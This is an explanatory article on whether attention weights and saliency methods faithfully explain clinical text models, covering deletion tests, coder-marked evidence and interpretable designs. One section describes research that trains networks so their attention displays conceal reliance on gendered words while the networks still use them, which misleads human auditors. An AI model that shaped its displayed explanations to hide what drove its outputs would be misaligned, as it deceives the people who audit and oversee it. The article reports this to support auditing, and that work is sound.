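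The adversary succeeded up to a point. On diabetes, its attention diverged from the original by an average of 0.41 while its F1 score stayed at 0.775, but when stronger pressure to diverge raised the divergence to 0.65, the score dropped to 0.690. On anemia, the divergence was 0.48 and the score was 0.942. Alternative weights were again hardest to find for summaries of patients with diabetes. The simple network scored only 0.503 with the adversary's diabetes weights. The adversary's anemia weights were as good as the originals, giving the simple network a score of 0.932, and Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to those weights having stayed closer to the original.

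These results narrow Jain and Wallace's claim but don't refute it. Two networks with the same accuracy and nearly the same outputs can highlight noticeably different words in the same summary, and a hospital might have bought either. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this "should provide pause" to anyone who wants attention to give the one true, faithful explanation. They add that someone who wants only a plausible explanation need not worry about alternatives, but does need people to judge it, as in the CAML test.

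### Training attention to mislead

The adversary had no particular words to hide. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to conceal their use of chosen words. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = −λ × log(1 − total attention on the forbidden words)

The penalty is zero when the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches 1.

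In one task, a network read short biographies and classified each person as a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians so that gender became a useful clue. An ordinary LSTM put 50.3% of its attention on gendered words such as "she" and "Mr." and was right 96.4% of the time. When training penalized attention to those words, their share fell to 0.08%, but accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Accuracy without access to gendered words was 93.3%, so the penalized network was evidently still using them. People who saw its attention highlights concluded that it did not rely on gender.

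The networks could still use the forbidden words while giving them little attention, and they did so in more than one way. An LSTM can pass the information to neighbouring positions and attend to those. When Pruthi and colleagues prevented this, networks tended to make the vectors of the forbidden words larger, to offset the small weights. A weight of 0.5 on a vector of size 2 contributes as much as a weight of 0.01 on a vector of size 100. Even a network that passed no information between positions cut its attention on gendered words from 51.4% to 1.3%, while its accuracy went from 96.3% to 96.2%.

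Ordinary training contains no such penalty, and these experiments give no reason to think that hospital models rely on words with low attention weights. But they do mean that a low weight can't rule out a word's influence on the prediction. An auditor who suspected that the diabetes clinic's template phrase was affecting predictions would learn little from seeing that it wasn't highlighted, and should delete the phrase and run the network again.

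### Training attention to be more faithful

If mixed hidden states are the problem, one remedy is to make them more distinct. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) trains LSTMs with a penalty on conicity, a measure of how closely the hidden states point in the same direction. In the metformin example, the penalty would discourage states as similar as 1.00, 0.98 and 1.02. The resulting attention weights were more faithful in tests that removed hidden states until the decision changed, and they agreed better with human readings of the text.

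Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the mixing in place and gave each word in the vocabulary an extra learned score, s, which is the same wherever the word occurs. The network then computes

d = sum over n of α_n × s_n × h_n

They tested five kinds of network, including BERT, on data that included drug-reaction tweets and the MIMIC anemia summaries. They deleted words, starting with the highest-ranked, until the prediction changed, which should take few deletions if the ranking is good. The figures are averages over the networks for the simplest version of the method.

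| Ranking of the words | Tweets, without and with s | Anemia, without and with s |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 88%, 72% | 28%, 24% |
| Attention weight × gradient | 77%, 34% | 10%, 2% |

For anemia, the best figure means that deleting about 44 words of a summary was enough to change the prediction, down from about 220. But most of the gain is in the second row, where the gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the attention weight changes. In a network like CAML, the gradient of z with respect to α_n is β·h_n, so multiplying it by α_n gives exactly position n's contribution to the score. The attention weight alone remained a poor guide. Deleting the single word with the most attention changed only 3.0% of the anemia predictions without the extra scores and 2.5% with them.

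Some of the improvement may also come from the networks rather than from their explanations. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that once a network had the extra scores, leave-one-out and gradient rankings usually needed fewer deletions too. Perhaps these networks base their predictions on fewer words, which would be a real benefit, but not one due to attention.

BERT did worst. With attention weights alone, changing its prediction required deleting 59% of the words on average, compared with 41% for the network that does no mixing.

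### Transformers with many heads and layers

CAML and the LSTMs have one attention layer, just before the output. A transformer has attention in every layer, and each layer has several heads, which compute separate sets of weights. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a developer who wants to highlight the words in a note by attention weight has 144 sets of weights to choose from or combine.

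Choosing a single attention head to explain a prediction is risky. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) notes in its account of earlier work that some of BERT's heads attend to a fixed position, such as the next word, and others to a particular grammatical relation, but no single head captures several relations. The heads with the most striking weights are also not the most important ones. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes ablation experiments from 2019 in which researchers could remove some prominent heads with almost no effect. Heads that put high weights on adjacent words mattered least, while heads with lower average weights that responded to rare words, of which clinical notes contain many, were essential for unusual inputs.

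The gap between a weight and its effect is also wider than in CAML. At each position, a transformer layer adds up value vectors, which its heads compute from the hidden states, and multiplies each by its attention weight. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, calculate how much a token adds to the layer's output o in the direction in which o points:

contribution = α × (length of v / length of o) × cos(o, v)

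Here v is the token's value vector. The cosine ranges from 1, when v and o point the same way, to −1, when they point in opposite directions. The contributions of all tokens and heads add up to 1.

Suppose three tokens have attention weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and their value vectors are single numbers, −0.1, 2 and 1. The output is the weighted sum, −0.07 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.43, so the tokens contribute about −16%, 93% and 23% of it. The token with 70% of the attention slightly reduces the output, and nearly all of the output comes from the token with 20% of the attention.

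Something similar happens routinely in large language models, which often put much of their attention on the first token, usually a start-of-text marker. Researchers call this token an attention sink. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights explained only 5.5% of the variation in contributions across all tokens. Without the first token, they explained 45%, and weights combined with direction explained 83%.

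Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that a sink's value vector tends to point away from the others, and that shrinking it to zero made the model worse at predicting text. They think it cancels the combined effect of many small weights on irrelevant words, whereas researchers had generally assumed that sinks were a harmless place to put attention that a head doesn't need. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a sink can dominate a head's output if its value vector is large. Hiding the first token would make a display of attention weights look more sensible, but it could leave out something that the model depends on.

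Cunningham and Muça Cirone also removed the tokens that each measure ranked highest, except the sinks, and checked how much worse four models predicted text. Contribution weights were the best guide to which tokens mattered, and raw attention was the worst. The texts were mathematics problems and educational web pages, so the result still needs checking on clinical notes.

However, contribution weights describe only one layer. By the second layer, the vector at "daily" may already contain information about metformin, and each further layer mixes the vectors again. An older method by Abnar and Zuidema treats the layers as a network of pipes and traces the flow of attention back to the original tokens. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that this method's results agree better with gradients and ablation than raw attention does.

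Another approach is to test what attention heads do, rather than read their weights as explanations. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaces heads with short programs that imitate their attention patterns, then measures how the whole model behaves. The models did better with these programs than with the same heads removed, which suggests that the programs capture part of the heads' function. This method helps explain how a model works in general, but it would do little to help a doctor understand a prediction about a single note.

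Crude averages of attention can work well for finding supporting text. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, had two language models summarise radiology reports and conversations between doctors and patients. For each word a model wrote, they averaged the attention over every layer and head and found the source sentence with the largest total. They cited a sentence as support for a statement if it ranked first for enough of the statement's words. Measured against citations chosen by another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, these citations had F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.97 on the radiology reports and 0.88 and 0.94 on the conversations. When the models named their own sources, they scored between 0.29 and 0.42, not much better than random choice.

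The same weights were less good at revealing invented statements. Yan and colleagues expected a model's attention to be more scattered when it wrote something the source did not support. This signal had an AUC of 0.77 (0.5 is chance) for HuatuoGPT-Vision, a model with medical training, but only 0.59 for the general-purpose Qwen3. Withholding the fifth of HuatuoGPT-Vision's statements with the most scattered attention raised the share that were fully supported from 61.7% to 72.6%.

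Yan and colleagues call their citations "correlational, not causal". Comparing the citations with Claude's choices could not have shown causation, because Claude judged which sentences supported a statement without information about what had produced it. A medical coder can still use such a citation but needs to read the cited sentence, because 37% of the HuatuoGPT statements whose citations matched Claude's exactly lacked full support in the source.

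## How do word-level explanations fare when tested on medical records?

Researchers test word-level explanations for faithfulness by deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the output changes. They test for plausibility by comparing the highlights with passages that professional coders marked as evidence for a code. Both tests are recent in medical coding, and a 2024 study by Edin and colleagues found no earlier work on the task that had measured faithfulness.

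### Scoring an explanation by deletion

Suppose a network gives a long note a probability of 0.90 for a diabetes code, and a saliency method has ranked the note's words. A program masks the top-ranked word, and the probability falls to 0.60. It then masks the next word as well, and the probability falls to 0.30. The drops from the original output are 0.30 and 0.60, so the average drop is 0.45. Researchers call this average comprehensiveness:

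comprehensiveness = (1/K) × sum over k from 1 to K of [f(x) − f(x without its k top-ranked words)]

Here f is the probability and K is the number of words removed, which is two in the example. A high score means the top-ranked words affected the network's prediction.

Sufficiency is the same average with the lowest-ranked words removed first. If the ranking is good, removing those words should make little difference, so a lower score is better, despite the name. Highlighting irrelevant words tends to lower comprehensiveness, and overlooking relevant words tends to raise sufficiency.

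Unfortunately, both scores depend on the network as well as on the explanation. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models that read the same four words:

A = 0.2·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.1·x3 + 0.4·x4

B = 0.1·x2 + 0.7·x3 + 0.2·x4

With all four words present, both models output 1. Removing the words in order of weight lowers A's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average comprehensiveness score of 0.75, and B's by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.90. The scores should be equal, since each model's weights explain it perfectly, but B scores higher only because it relies mostly on one word.

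Redundant words can also lower an explanation's score. If either of two words is enough for a network, as in the toy diabetes network, removing one of them has no effect. In one such model with four words, no ranking could score above 0.60, while a ranking for a similar model that needed both words of each pair could reach 0.925. Medical records are so repetitive that even a perfect explanation of a coding network may get a mediocre score.

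The limits differ in real networks as well. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared networks using such scores. They suspect that counting the deletions needed to change a prediction, as Chrysostomou and Aletras did, has the same weakness, because a network that relies on fewer words needs fewer deletions.

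Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest scores that any ranking of the words could get for that network and text, and then calculate

normalized score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

If the limits in the diabetes example are 0.10 and 0.50, the score of 0.45 becomes 0.35/0.40 = 0.875, which is close to the best possible. For another network with limits of 0.10 and 0.80, the same score would become 0.50.

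Finding the exact limits requires trying every possible order of removing the words, which is feasible only for texts of about a dozen words. For longer texts, the researchers keep a few promising orders and extend them one word at a time. Keeping B orders for a text of N words takes about B × N² runs of the network. Five orders were enough on most of their datasets, but one needed 1,000. With B at 5, a 2,000-word discharge summary would take 20 million runs for one code, so a hospital could practically normalize scores for a sample of summaries at most.

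Normalization often changed which network appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed how the methods ranked within a network. The raw scores are therefore enough for choosing between two saliency methods for a single network. Both raw and normalized scores are still open to the older objection that masked text is unlike any text in the network's training data. Edin and colleagues also relay the criticism that a deletion test is a kind of saliency method, so it may give higher scores to methods that resemble it.

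### What the coders marked

Testing the plausibility of explanations requires a record of what experts count as evidence. *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) provided the first public record of this kind for medical coding. Professional coders reread 302 admissions from MIMIC-III, assigned codes from scratch and highlighted the text that justified each one. The highlights average about two tokens.

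One team coded as if for a hospital's bill and marked sufficient evidence, meaning just enough to justify each code. It covered all 302 admissions, averaging 11 codes and 13 evidence spans per admission. The other team coded as if for doctors' fees and marked complete evidence. This took much longer, so the team covered only 52 of the admissions, averaging 31 codes and 107 spans per admission.

The difference affects how to score a network. If a summary mentions hypertension four times and the coder marked only the first, a network that highlights the third gets no credit, although any coder would accept its evidence. But the sufficient evidence covers far more admissions, and Edin and colleagues used it for their tests.

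The complete evidence also has gaps. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh and colleagues (2025) compared the notes that both teams had read and found 331 matching codes. The complete evidence should have contained the sufficient evidence for every one of these codes, but by a strict comparison it did so for only 55. Some spans also make little sense alone. For example, one coder marked only "in the distant past" as evidence for a history of smoking.

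Coders do not agree much before they talk to each other. Cheng and colleagues had the two coders on each team mark the same three admissions independently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.53 for sufficient evidence and 0.24 for complete evidence. Often the coders had marked the same fact in different places, and one coder was inexperienced. After they reviewed each other's work and a supervisor settled the remaining disputes, agreement rose to 0.97 and 0.96. The later figures show that the coders could reach a consensus, but a network cannot discuss its highlights, so the earlier figures are a fairer standard for it.

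### AttInGrad and training for robustness

Edin and colleagues used MDACE to test explanations of a 131-million-parameter transformer that assigns codes to discharge summaries. Attention weights and input times gradient both made many mistakes, but seldom the same ones. AttInGrad multiplies the two scores, so it favours words that both methods rate highly.

They also tried to make the network itself depend less on irrelevant words, using three forms of robustness training. The first penalizes large gradients, so that small changes to the input affect the output less. The second adds the most damaging small disturbance it can find to the word vectors and trains the network to assign the right codes anyway. The third, token masking, hides about 90% of the input and trains the network to give the same output from what remains.

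None of these methods uses evidence spans in training. For comparison, the researchers trained a supervised network with Cheng and colleagues' method, which pushes the attention weights towards the spans that coders marked. They trained each kind of network ten times and tested it on 61 summaries. The F1 score in the table measures how closely the highlighted tokens match the coders' spans, and "no highlight" is the share of codes for which no token scored high enough to be highlighted.

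| Network and method | F1 against coders | No highlight | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, attention | 0.422 | 13.5% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary, attention | 0.366 | 21.1% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary, input times gradient | 0.316 | 9.5% | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary, AttInGrad | 0.415 | 3.0% | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Token masking, AttInGrad | 0.419 | 2.8% | 0.86 | 0.18 |

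The last two columns cover only the 100 highest-ranked tokens, because almost any sensible ranking scores close to perfect over a whole summary. Each drop is also divided by the original probability, so the 0.45 in the diabetes example would become 0.50. A random ranking scores 0.03 for comprehensiveness and 0.92 for sufficiency, so all the methods in the table find words that affect the network's predictions.

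AttInGrad's explanations are nearly as plausible as the supervised network's. Using it saves coders a lot of work, because they would otherwise have to mark new evidence for every version of the code system. It still relies on some human evidence, because the researchers used coders' spans from 60 other summaries to choose the score above which a token counts as highlighted.

The faithfulness scores in the three rows for the ordinary network can be compared with each other. AttInGrad does better than attention on both measures. It also does better than input times gradient on comprehensiveness but slightly worse on sufficiency, so multiplying by attention apparently lowers the ranking of some words that the network uses.

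Edin and colleagues also compare their approach with the supervised one, whose sufficiency score is more than twice as high (0.42 against 0.18). But the scores come from two different networks and are not normalized, and Edin and colleagues themselves criticise two earlier studies for using these measures to compare networks. The comparison therefore cannot establish that their explanations are more faithful than the supervised ones.

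Robustness training contributed little to the result. Token masking raised AttInGrad's F1 score by 0.004, while the scores of individual training runs typically varied by about 0.03. It raised the score of the input-times-gradient method more, from 0.316 to 0.331. The researchers tried robustness training to make the networks rely on fewer irrelevant words, but they could not show that it did. The training did not make the networks less accurate at coding.

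LIME and Kernel SHAP took about 45 minutes per summary on a powerful graphics processor, so the researchers tested them on only one trained network. Their explanations were also less plausible than AttInGrad's on this task, with F1 scores of 0.361 for LIME and 0.215 for Kernel SHAP, compared with 0.399 for AttInGrad.

Attention did badly partly because it often highlighted punctuation and formatting. Tokens without a letter or digit made up 32% of the summaries but only 6% of the coders' evidence. The researchers think the network stores information about nearby words at these positions, much as an LSTM can carry "metformin" forward to "daily". Nothing in training determines where the information goes, which would explain why attention's F1 score varied so much between repeated training runs.

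When the researchers set the scores of these tokens to zero, attention's F1 score rose from 0.365 to 0.402. This did not change the network, and, as with attention sinks, the cleaner display may hide something the network depends on.

### Near misses

The highlights would be more useful to a coder than an F1 score of 0.42 suggests. Beckh and colleagues took the supervised network and the unsupervised network with the best explanations from this study, and sorted AttInGrad's highlights by how close they came to the coders' evidence. In about 80% of cases, the supervised network's highlights included at least one correct token. Exact matches were much rarer and mostly involved well-defined terms such as "anemia" or "osteoarthritis".

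Requiring only one correct token is lenient. If the coder marked "acute systolic heart failure", a highlight on "acute" alone would pass. But many of the highlights that failed were arguably correct. Two of the researchers read the highlights that shared no token with the coders' evidence and judged that 46% of the supervised network's and 53% of the unsupervised network's had the same meaning as that evidence, usually because they were another mention of the same condition. Counting these as correct would raise the supervised network's score from 80% to nearly 90%. However, the two researchers had only basic medical knowledge and saw the phrases without their context, where a word like "denies" might have changed their judgment.

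Some of the remaining misses have simple causes. For example, the networks received "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" in capitals as nine fragments and highlighted none of the relevant ones. Other highlights are harder to judge. For a shingles code, a network highlighted both "shingles" and "acyclovir", an antiviral drug. Coders would not accept a drug as the main evidence for a diagnosis, since doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition. But the network may well have used the drug name, in which case MDACE counts a faithful highlight as an error.

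The test also leaves out the cases in which a coder most needs help, those where the supervised network suggested a wrong code, because no coder had marked evidence for these codes. The results therefore cannot show whether the highlights would help a coder notice a wrong suggestion or make it look convincing. The test covers only codes that the human coders assigned, including the 36% that the network failed to predict, for which a working system would display nothing.

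Including the missed codes lowers the scores. In the study by Edin and colleagues, AttInGrad's F1 score for the ordinary network was 0.439 on codes it had predicted and 0.357 on codes it had missed. The higher figure is the relevant one for the highlights that coders would see on correct suggestions.

### Asking coders directly

Coders can also rate highlights directly, which gives credit for a second mention that the answer key lacks. In 2022, Kim and colleagues had certified coders rate snippets from two methods of explaining a transformer called RAC. The coders accepted 62% of the snippets from one method and 9% from the other.

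The more successful one chose its snippets by attention weight, much as CAML did. The other used distillation, in which a simple model learns to imitate a complex one. For each code, the researchers trained a linear model to reproduce RAC's scores from the words in the summary, then used that model's weights to choose the passage.

A linear model's weights explain that model perfectly, but here it is only a stand-in for RAC. Its F1 score for assigning codes was 0.46, compared with 0.59 for RAC, so the two must often have assigned different codes. The coders rated only codes that both systems had predicted, but the systems may have predicted even these for different reasons. A linear model also gives a word the same weight wherever it appears, which may help explain why the coders rejected so many of its snippets.

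Kim and colleagues concluded that a coding system like theirs still needs professional coders to check its evidence, even though RAC assigned codes more accurately than people. The comparison may understate human accuracy because, according to *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022), the team measured it through a "primitive web interface", and coders might do better with their usual software. The conclusion about evidence does not depend on that comparison.

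### A language model that quotes its evidence

Newer systems write out their evidence. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to list relevant phrases from a record and give the code for each. They trained it first on about 200,000 short phrases paired with codes, then on 248 complete documents with marked evidence. On MDACE, its F1 score for the codes was 0.572, compared with 0.548 for a transformer of the type Edin and colleagues adapted and at most 0.46 for systems built on OpenAI's GPT-5.

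The researchers found 98.9% of the quoted phrases word for word in the record, and most of the others contained small changes, such as "Astha" for "Asthma". The hit rate, which requires some overlap with a coder's span, was 74.5%. It fell to 54.2% when the overlap had to cover more than half of the two spans' combined text. Because a record may state the same fact in several places, the researchers also had GPT-5.1 match phrases by meaning, and it found counterparts for 73.9% of the coders' evidence.

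A coder would benefit from these results because quotations that appear in the record are easy to find and check, and invented evidence seems to be rare. However, the scores rely on coders' spans, which can show only whether the evidence is plausible, not whether it is faithful, although Zhang and colleagues describe MDACE as a benchmark for "evidence faithfulness".

The model writes each phrase before its code, so the phrase can influence the code, which gives some reason for optimism. Training the model to write evidence also raised its coding score from 0.368 to 0.439 when it learned from the complete documents alone. But the model still has access to the whole record while it writes the code, so it could be responding to a clinic's template or a drug list instead. A direct test would be to replace the quoted phrase with another diagnosis and check whether the code changes to match.

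### Do small edits move the highlights?

Doctors word the same finding in different ways, so a coder might expect small edits that don't change the predicted code to have little effect on the highlights. *DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) searches for exceptions. It finds the words whose replacement would most disturb the highlights, then uses a language model trained on similar text to suggest substitutes that fit the context. It keeps the substitute that changes the highlights most without changing the predicted labels.

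In one example, a patient reviewing the antidepressant Zoloft said they did not feel "much better or happier". Replacing "happier" with "anything" left the predicted rating at 4 out of 10, with the same confidence. But many words that had counted in favour of the rating now counted against it, and vice versa.

The researchers measured the change with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets of scores have the same pattern, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The table shows the averages for networks with ordinary training.

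| Texts | Gradients | Integrated gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' drug reviews | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Abstracts of cancer research | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-III discharge summaries | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

On discharge summaries, the edits could make integrated gradients produce highlights unrelated to the original ones while the network still assigned the same codes. The program searches for the worst case, so ordinary differences in wording should change the highlights less. It also sums the scores for all the predicted codes, whereas a coder looks at one code at a time, and the highlights for a single code might be more or less stable than the combined ones.

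The edits are medically sensible in that they read naturally, but some change the meaning. In another version of the Zoloft review, "sexual dysfunction" became "nerve dysfunction". A program that rates medical sentences for similarity gave the two versions 0.93 out of 1, but a drug-safety reviewer would record a different side effect.

If an edit removes one clue and the network relies on another instead, a faithful explanation has to change, so a change in the highlights is not necessarily a fault in the explanation. Stability doesn't prove faithfulness either. A program that always highlighted the first ten words of a note would be almost perfectly stable but would reveal nothing about the network. Attention was the most stable method on the discharge summaries, but there are good reasons to doubt it on other grounds.

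Ivankay and colleagues could make the highlights more stable by training the network to resist such edits. Their best training method, which penalizes changes in the integrated gradients, raised the similarity for integrated gradients from 0.48 to 0.86 on drug reviews and from 0.06 to 0.65 on cancer abstracts. They report no results for this method on discharge summaries, which were the longest texts and had the least stable highlights. A simpler form of robust training did little there, leaving the similarity at 0.00 for integrated gradients and raising it from 0.70 to 0.76 for attention.

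### How much does agreement with coders reveal about the network?

Agreement with coders is good evidence that a highlight will help someone check a code, but much weaker evidence of how the network chose that code. Training on coders' spans raised the F1 score of the supervised network's attention weights from 0.366 to 0.422. If the network had begun to rely more on the evidence that coders use, the scores of the other saliency methods should also have risen noticeably, but input times gradient only went from 0.316 to 0.320, and integrated gradients from 0.319 to 0.322. Edin and colleagues suspect that the training mostly corrected the attention weights and changed little about how the network chooses codes. A company could therefore improve its score on MDACE without improving how its product assigns codes.

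The problem is worst when the network is wrong. Edin and colleagues point out that if a network relies on irrelevant text, an explanation can look sensible only by misrepresenting what the network used. Choosing a method for its agreement with coders may therefore favor the one that best hides such errors.

Agreement means more when a method has also done well in deletion tests on the same network. AttInGrad has done well in them, so when it highlights "endocarditis" for an endocarditis code, the network probably used the word. But the scores are averages, so some highlights will be exceptions.

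A more direct test would skip the saliency method and delete the evidence the coders marked. If the code's probability stayed high with every supporting passage gone, the network must have been relying on something else, such as a drug name or a template. Marking only sufficient evidence would not be enough for this test, because an unmarked second mention could keep the probability high. The 52 admissions with complete evidence are the natural place to start, although someone would first have to find the passages that the coders missed.

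## Can a model be built so that its explanation is part of the decision?

The methods covered so far explain an already trained network. Some researchers instead design the model so that it must compute its output from something a person can inspect, such as a typical patient, a short passage or a list of answers to questions about the note. What the clinician inspects may then affect the output, but it may not mean what its label suggests, and the steps before and after it can be as hard to follow as those in any other network.

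### Comparing the patient with a typical case

In *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*, van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022) introduced ProtoPatient, which reads an admission note and predicts the diagnoses the patient will have at discharge. For each of 1,266 diagnoses it learns a prototype, a vector of 256 numbers that represents a typical case. It makes a vector for the new note by taking an attention-weighted average, with separate weights for each diagnosis as in CAML, and then calculates

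d = distance between the note's vector and the prototype

p = 1/(1 + e^d)

A note that lies exactly on the prototype scores 0.5, and one at a distance of 2 scores 0.12. Distances are never negative, so no score can exceed 0.5. The scores can rank patients, but a doctor shouldn't treat them as probabilities.

ProtoPatient shows the doctor highlighted phrases from the new note beside phrases from an earlier patient's note. In one example, the new note was about a 35-year-old man hit by a bicycle. For cerebral hemorrhage, ProtoPatient matched "loss of consciousness for 6 minutes" and "coma score 9" with similar phrases about a patient struck by a vehicle. That earlier patient is the training case closest to the model's prototype for hemorrhage, so every patient flagged for hemorrhage is compared with the same earlier patient. The score depends on the prototype and not directly on the earlier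 patient's note.

This design did not reduce accuracy. ProtoPatient's AUC, averaged over the diagnoses, was 0.869, compared with 0.835 for PubMedBERT, the transformer it builds on. On notes from a different collection, the figures were 0.874 and 0.821. The prototypes don't account for all of this improvement. With the usual 768-number vectors, ProtoPatient scored 0.836, slightly below a PubMedBERT with the same kind of attention (0.841).

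To test faithfulness, van Aken and colleagues masked the highlighted words in steps of 10% and measured how quickly accuracy fell for sepsis, cerebral hemorrhage and pneumonia. Accuracy fell faster with ProtoPatient's highlights than with those of LIME and three other post hoc methods. The researchers take this as proof that ProtoPatient's explanations are more faithful, but they applied the post hoc methods to a different network, PubMedBERT. As with the deletion scores that Edin and colleagues criticised, a difference between the two networks could produce this result even if the explanations were equally good. A fairer test would have applied LIME to ProtoPatient.

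Two doctors also examined the output for 20 patients. They found that 21 of 23 prototypical patients showed typical signs of the diagnosis, and that 17 were helpful. The highlights were mostly relevant for 78 of 88 correct predictions, but also for 50 of 71 false alarms. Some of those 50 may be reasonable, since a patient can have a real risk factor without getting the disease. Still, a doctor who relied on irrelevant highlights to spot false alarms would miss most of them.

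ProtoPatient's weak point is how it compares patients. A doctor can see which two patients it treats as similar, but not why their vectors are close. The highlights are attention weights over token vectors that PubMedBERT has already mixed with information from other tokens. ProtoPatient also has only one prototype per diagnosis, although most diseases present in several ways.

### Choosing a passage and hiding the rest

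The language model that Zhang and colleagues trained to quote its evidence still had access to the whole record when it wrote each code. In a select-then-predict model, a selector reads the note and picks a passage, and a predictor receives only that passage. The clinician sees the same passage. If it is "type 2 diabetes, on metformin", the predictor cannot have responded to a template phrase elsewhere in the note.

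The selector can still use text outside the highlight, because it reads the whole record. Suppose a tool that suggests stopping amitriptyline has learned that doctors at the falls clinic often stop it. If the record contains the heading "Falls clinic", the selector highlights "confused overnight" in the nurse's notes; otherwise it highlights "slept well" in the same notes. The predictor then suggests stopping the drug only for the falls clinic's patients. The highlight shows exactly what the predictor received, but the heading determined the suggestion. Examining the predictor would not reveal this, but deleting the heading from the full record would.

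Training the selector and predictor together makes the problem worse, because it rewards any signal that conveys the right answer from one to the other. The selector could learn to pick a comma for patients with diabetes and a full stop for everyone else, and the predictor could learn to infer the diagnosis from the punctuation. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace trained the parts separately, using saliency scores from an ordinary network to choose the passages. This removes the incentive to develop such a code, but the choice of passage still depends on a network that nobody can interpret.

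Short passages can also lose information. If the selector picks "chest pain" and leaves out "denies", the predictor cannot recover the negation. Predicting outcomes such as readmission may require facts scattered across many notes.

A related system, *ClinStructor*, gives some idea of how much accuracy may be lost. K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025) had a large language model answer 50 fixed questions about each admission note, covering details such as the patient's age and current medications. A smaller language model then predicted death in intensive care from the answers alone. The best AUC was 0.869 with answers from one large model and 0.860 with answers from another, compared with 0.882 and 0.889 for the best small models that read the full notes.

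That is a small loss, and in return developers can control which information the predictor receives. For example, they can delete a question about a patient's occupation. But the predictor is still an opaque network. K and colleagues acknowledge that their system shows which information was available for a prediction, but not how each answer affected it.

### Asking fixed questions about a note

A linear model in the last step would show how each answer affected the prediction. Suppose a language model answers three questions about a discharge summary, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a linear model combines the answers into a readmission score:

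z = −1.0 + 0.5 × (smokes) + 1.2 × (has kidney disease) − 0.8 × (has a follow-up appointment)

For a smoker with kidney disease and no appointment, z is −1.0 + 0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7, which gives a probability of 0.67. A doctor can see that kidney disease contributed more than smoking. If the patient has never smoked, the doctor can correct that answer, which lowers the probability to 0.55. Booking an appointment would lower the original probability to 0.48, but the weight reflects a correlation, so the patient's actual risk may not fall by that much.

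McInerney, Young and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, tested this design on MIMIC data with Flan-T5, an open language model from Google. For the hospital notes, they asked whether the patient had each of the ten most common ICD codes, whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening. For chest X-ray reports, a radiologist wrote 105 questions. The linear model received either plain yes-or-no answers or scores from 0 to 1, calculated as

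score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where P is the probability that Flan-T5 gives to each word as its answer. The table gives the AUC for each version, for a linear model that uses up to 30,000 words as features, and for a clinical version of BERT.

| Task | Yes or no | Scores | 30,000 words | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.603 | 0.626 | 0.694 | 0.661 |
| Death in hospital | 0.719 | 0.806 | 0.872 | 0.874 |
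| Patient's conditions | 0.669 | 0.719 | 0.830 | 0.820 |
| X-ray findings | 0.828 | 0.889 | 0.952 | 0.991 |

Answers to a few questions evidently lose much of what the notes contain. This is partly due to the choice of questions, since ten common billing codes are a crude summary of a hospital stay. *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants* (2024), which applies a similar method to liver transplant notes, compares the method to a survey because it collects only what somebody thought to ask and the wording affects the answers.

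The weights can reveal odd patterns in the data. In the X-ray model, a sign of collapsed lung counted against atelectasis, the loss of air from part of a lung, even though a collapsed lung can cause it. McInerney and colleagues suspect the model learned this because radiologists who find something as urgent as a collapsed lung often don't go on to report the atelectasis.

Reviewers found a more serious problem of this kind in a model for children with head injuries. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, had a language model propose yes-or-no questions and keep those that best predicted traumatic brain injury. The first set of five questions had an AUC of 0.92. But one was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, and a mention reflects how the doctor wrote the note rather than the child's condition. Another was about a brain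 bleed, which doctors usually learn about from a scan. Many of the children had come from other hospitals already diagnosed.

The team removed those children, reworded the questions and gave the two hospital campuses equal weight. The final model's questions cover loss of consciousness (weight 1.58), altered mental state (0.73), headache (0.25), head trauma (0.08) and normal gait (−0.22). Its AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the widely used PECARN checklist and 0.88 for a longer list of suggested factors. Both of those are also readable models, so the comparison does not show how well an opaque network would have done. But the first model's flaws did not show in its accuracy, and an opaque network trained on the same notes could have used the same clues without anybody noticing.

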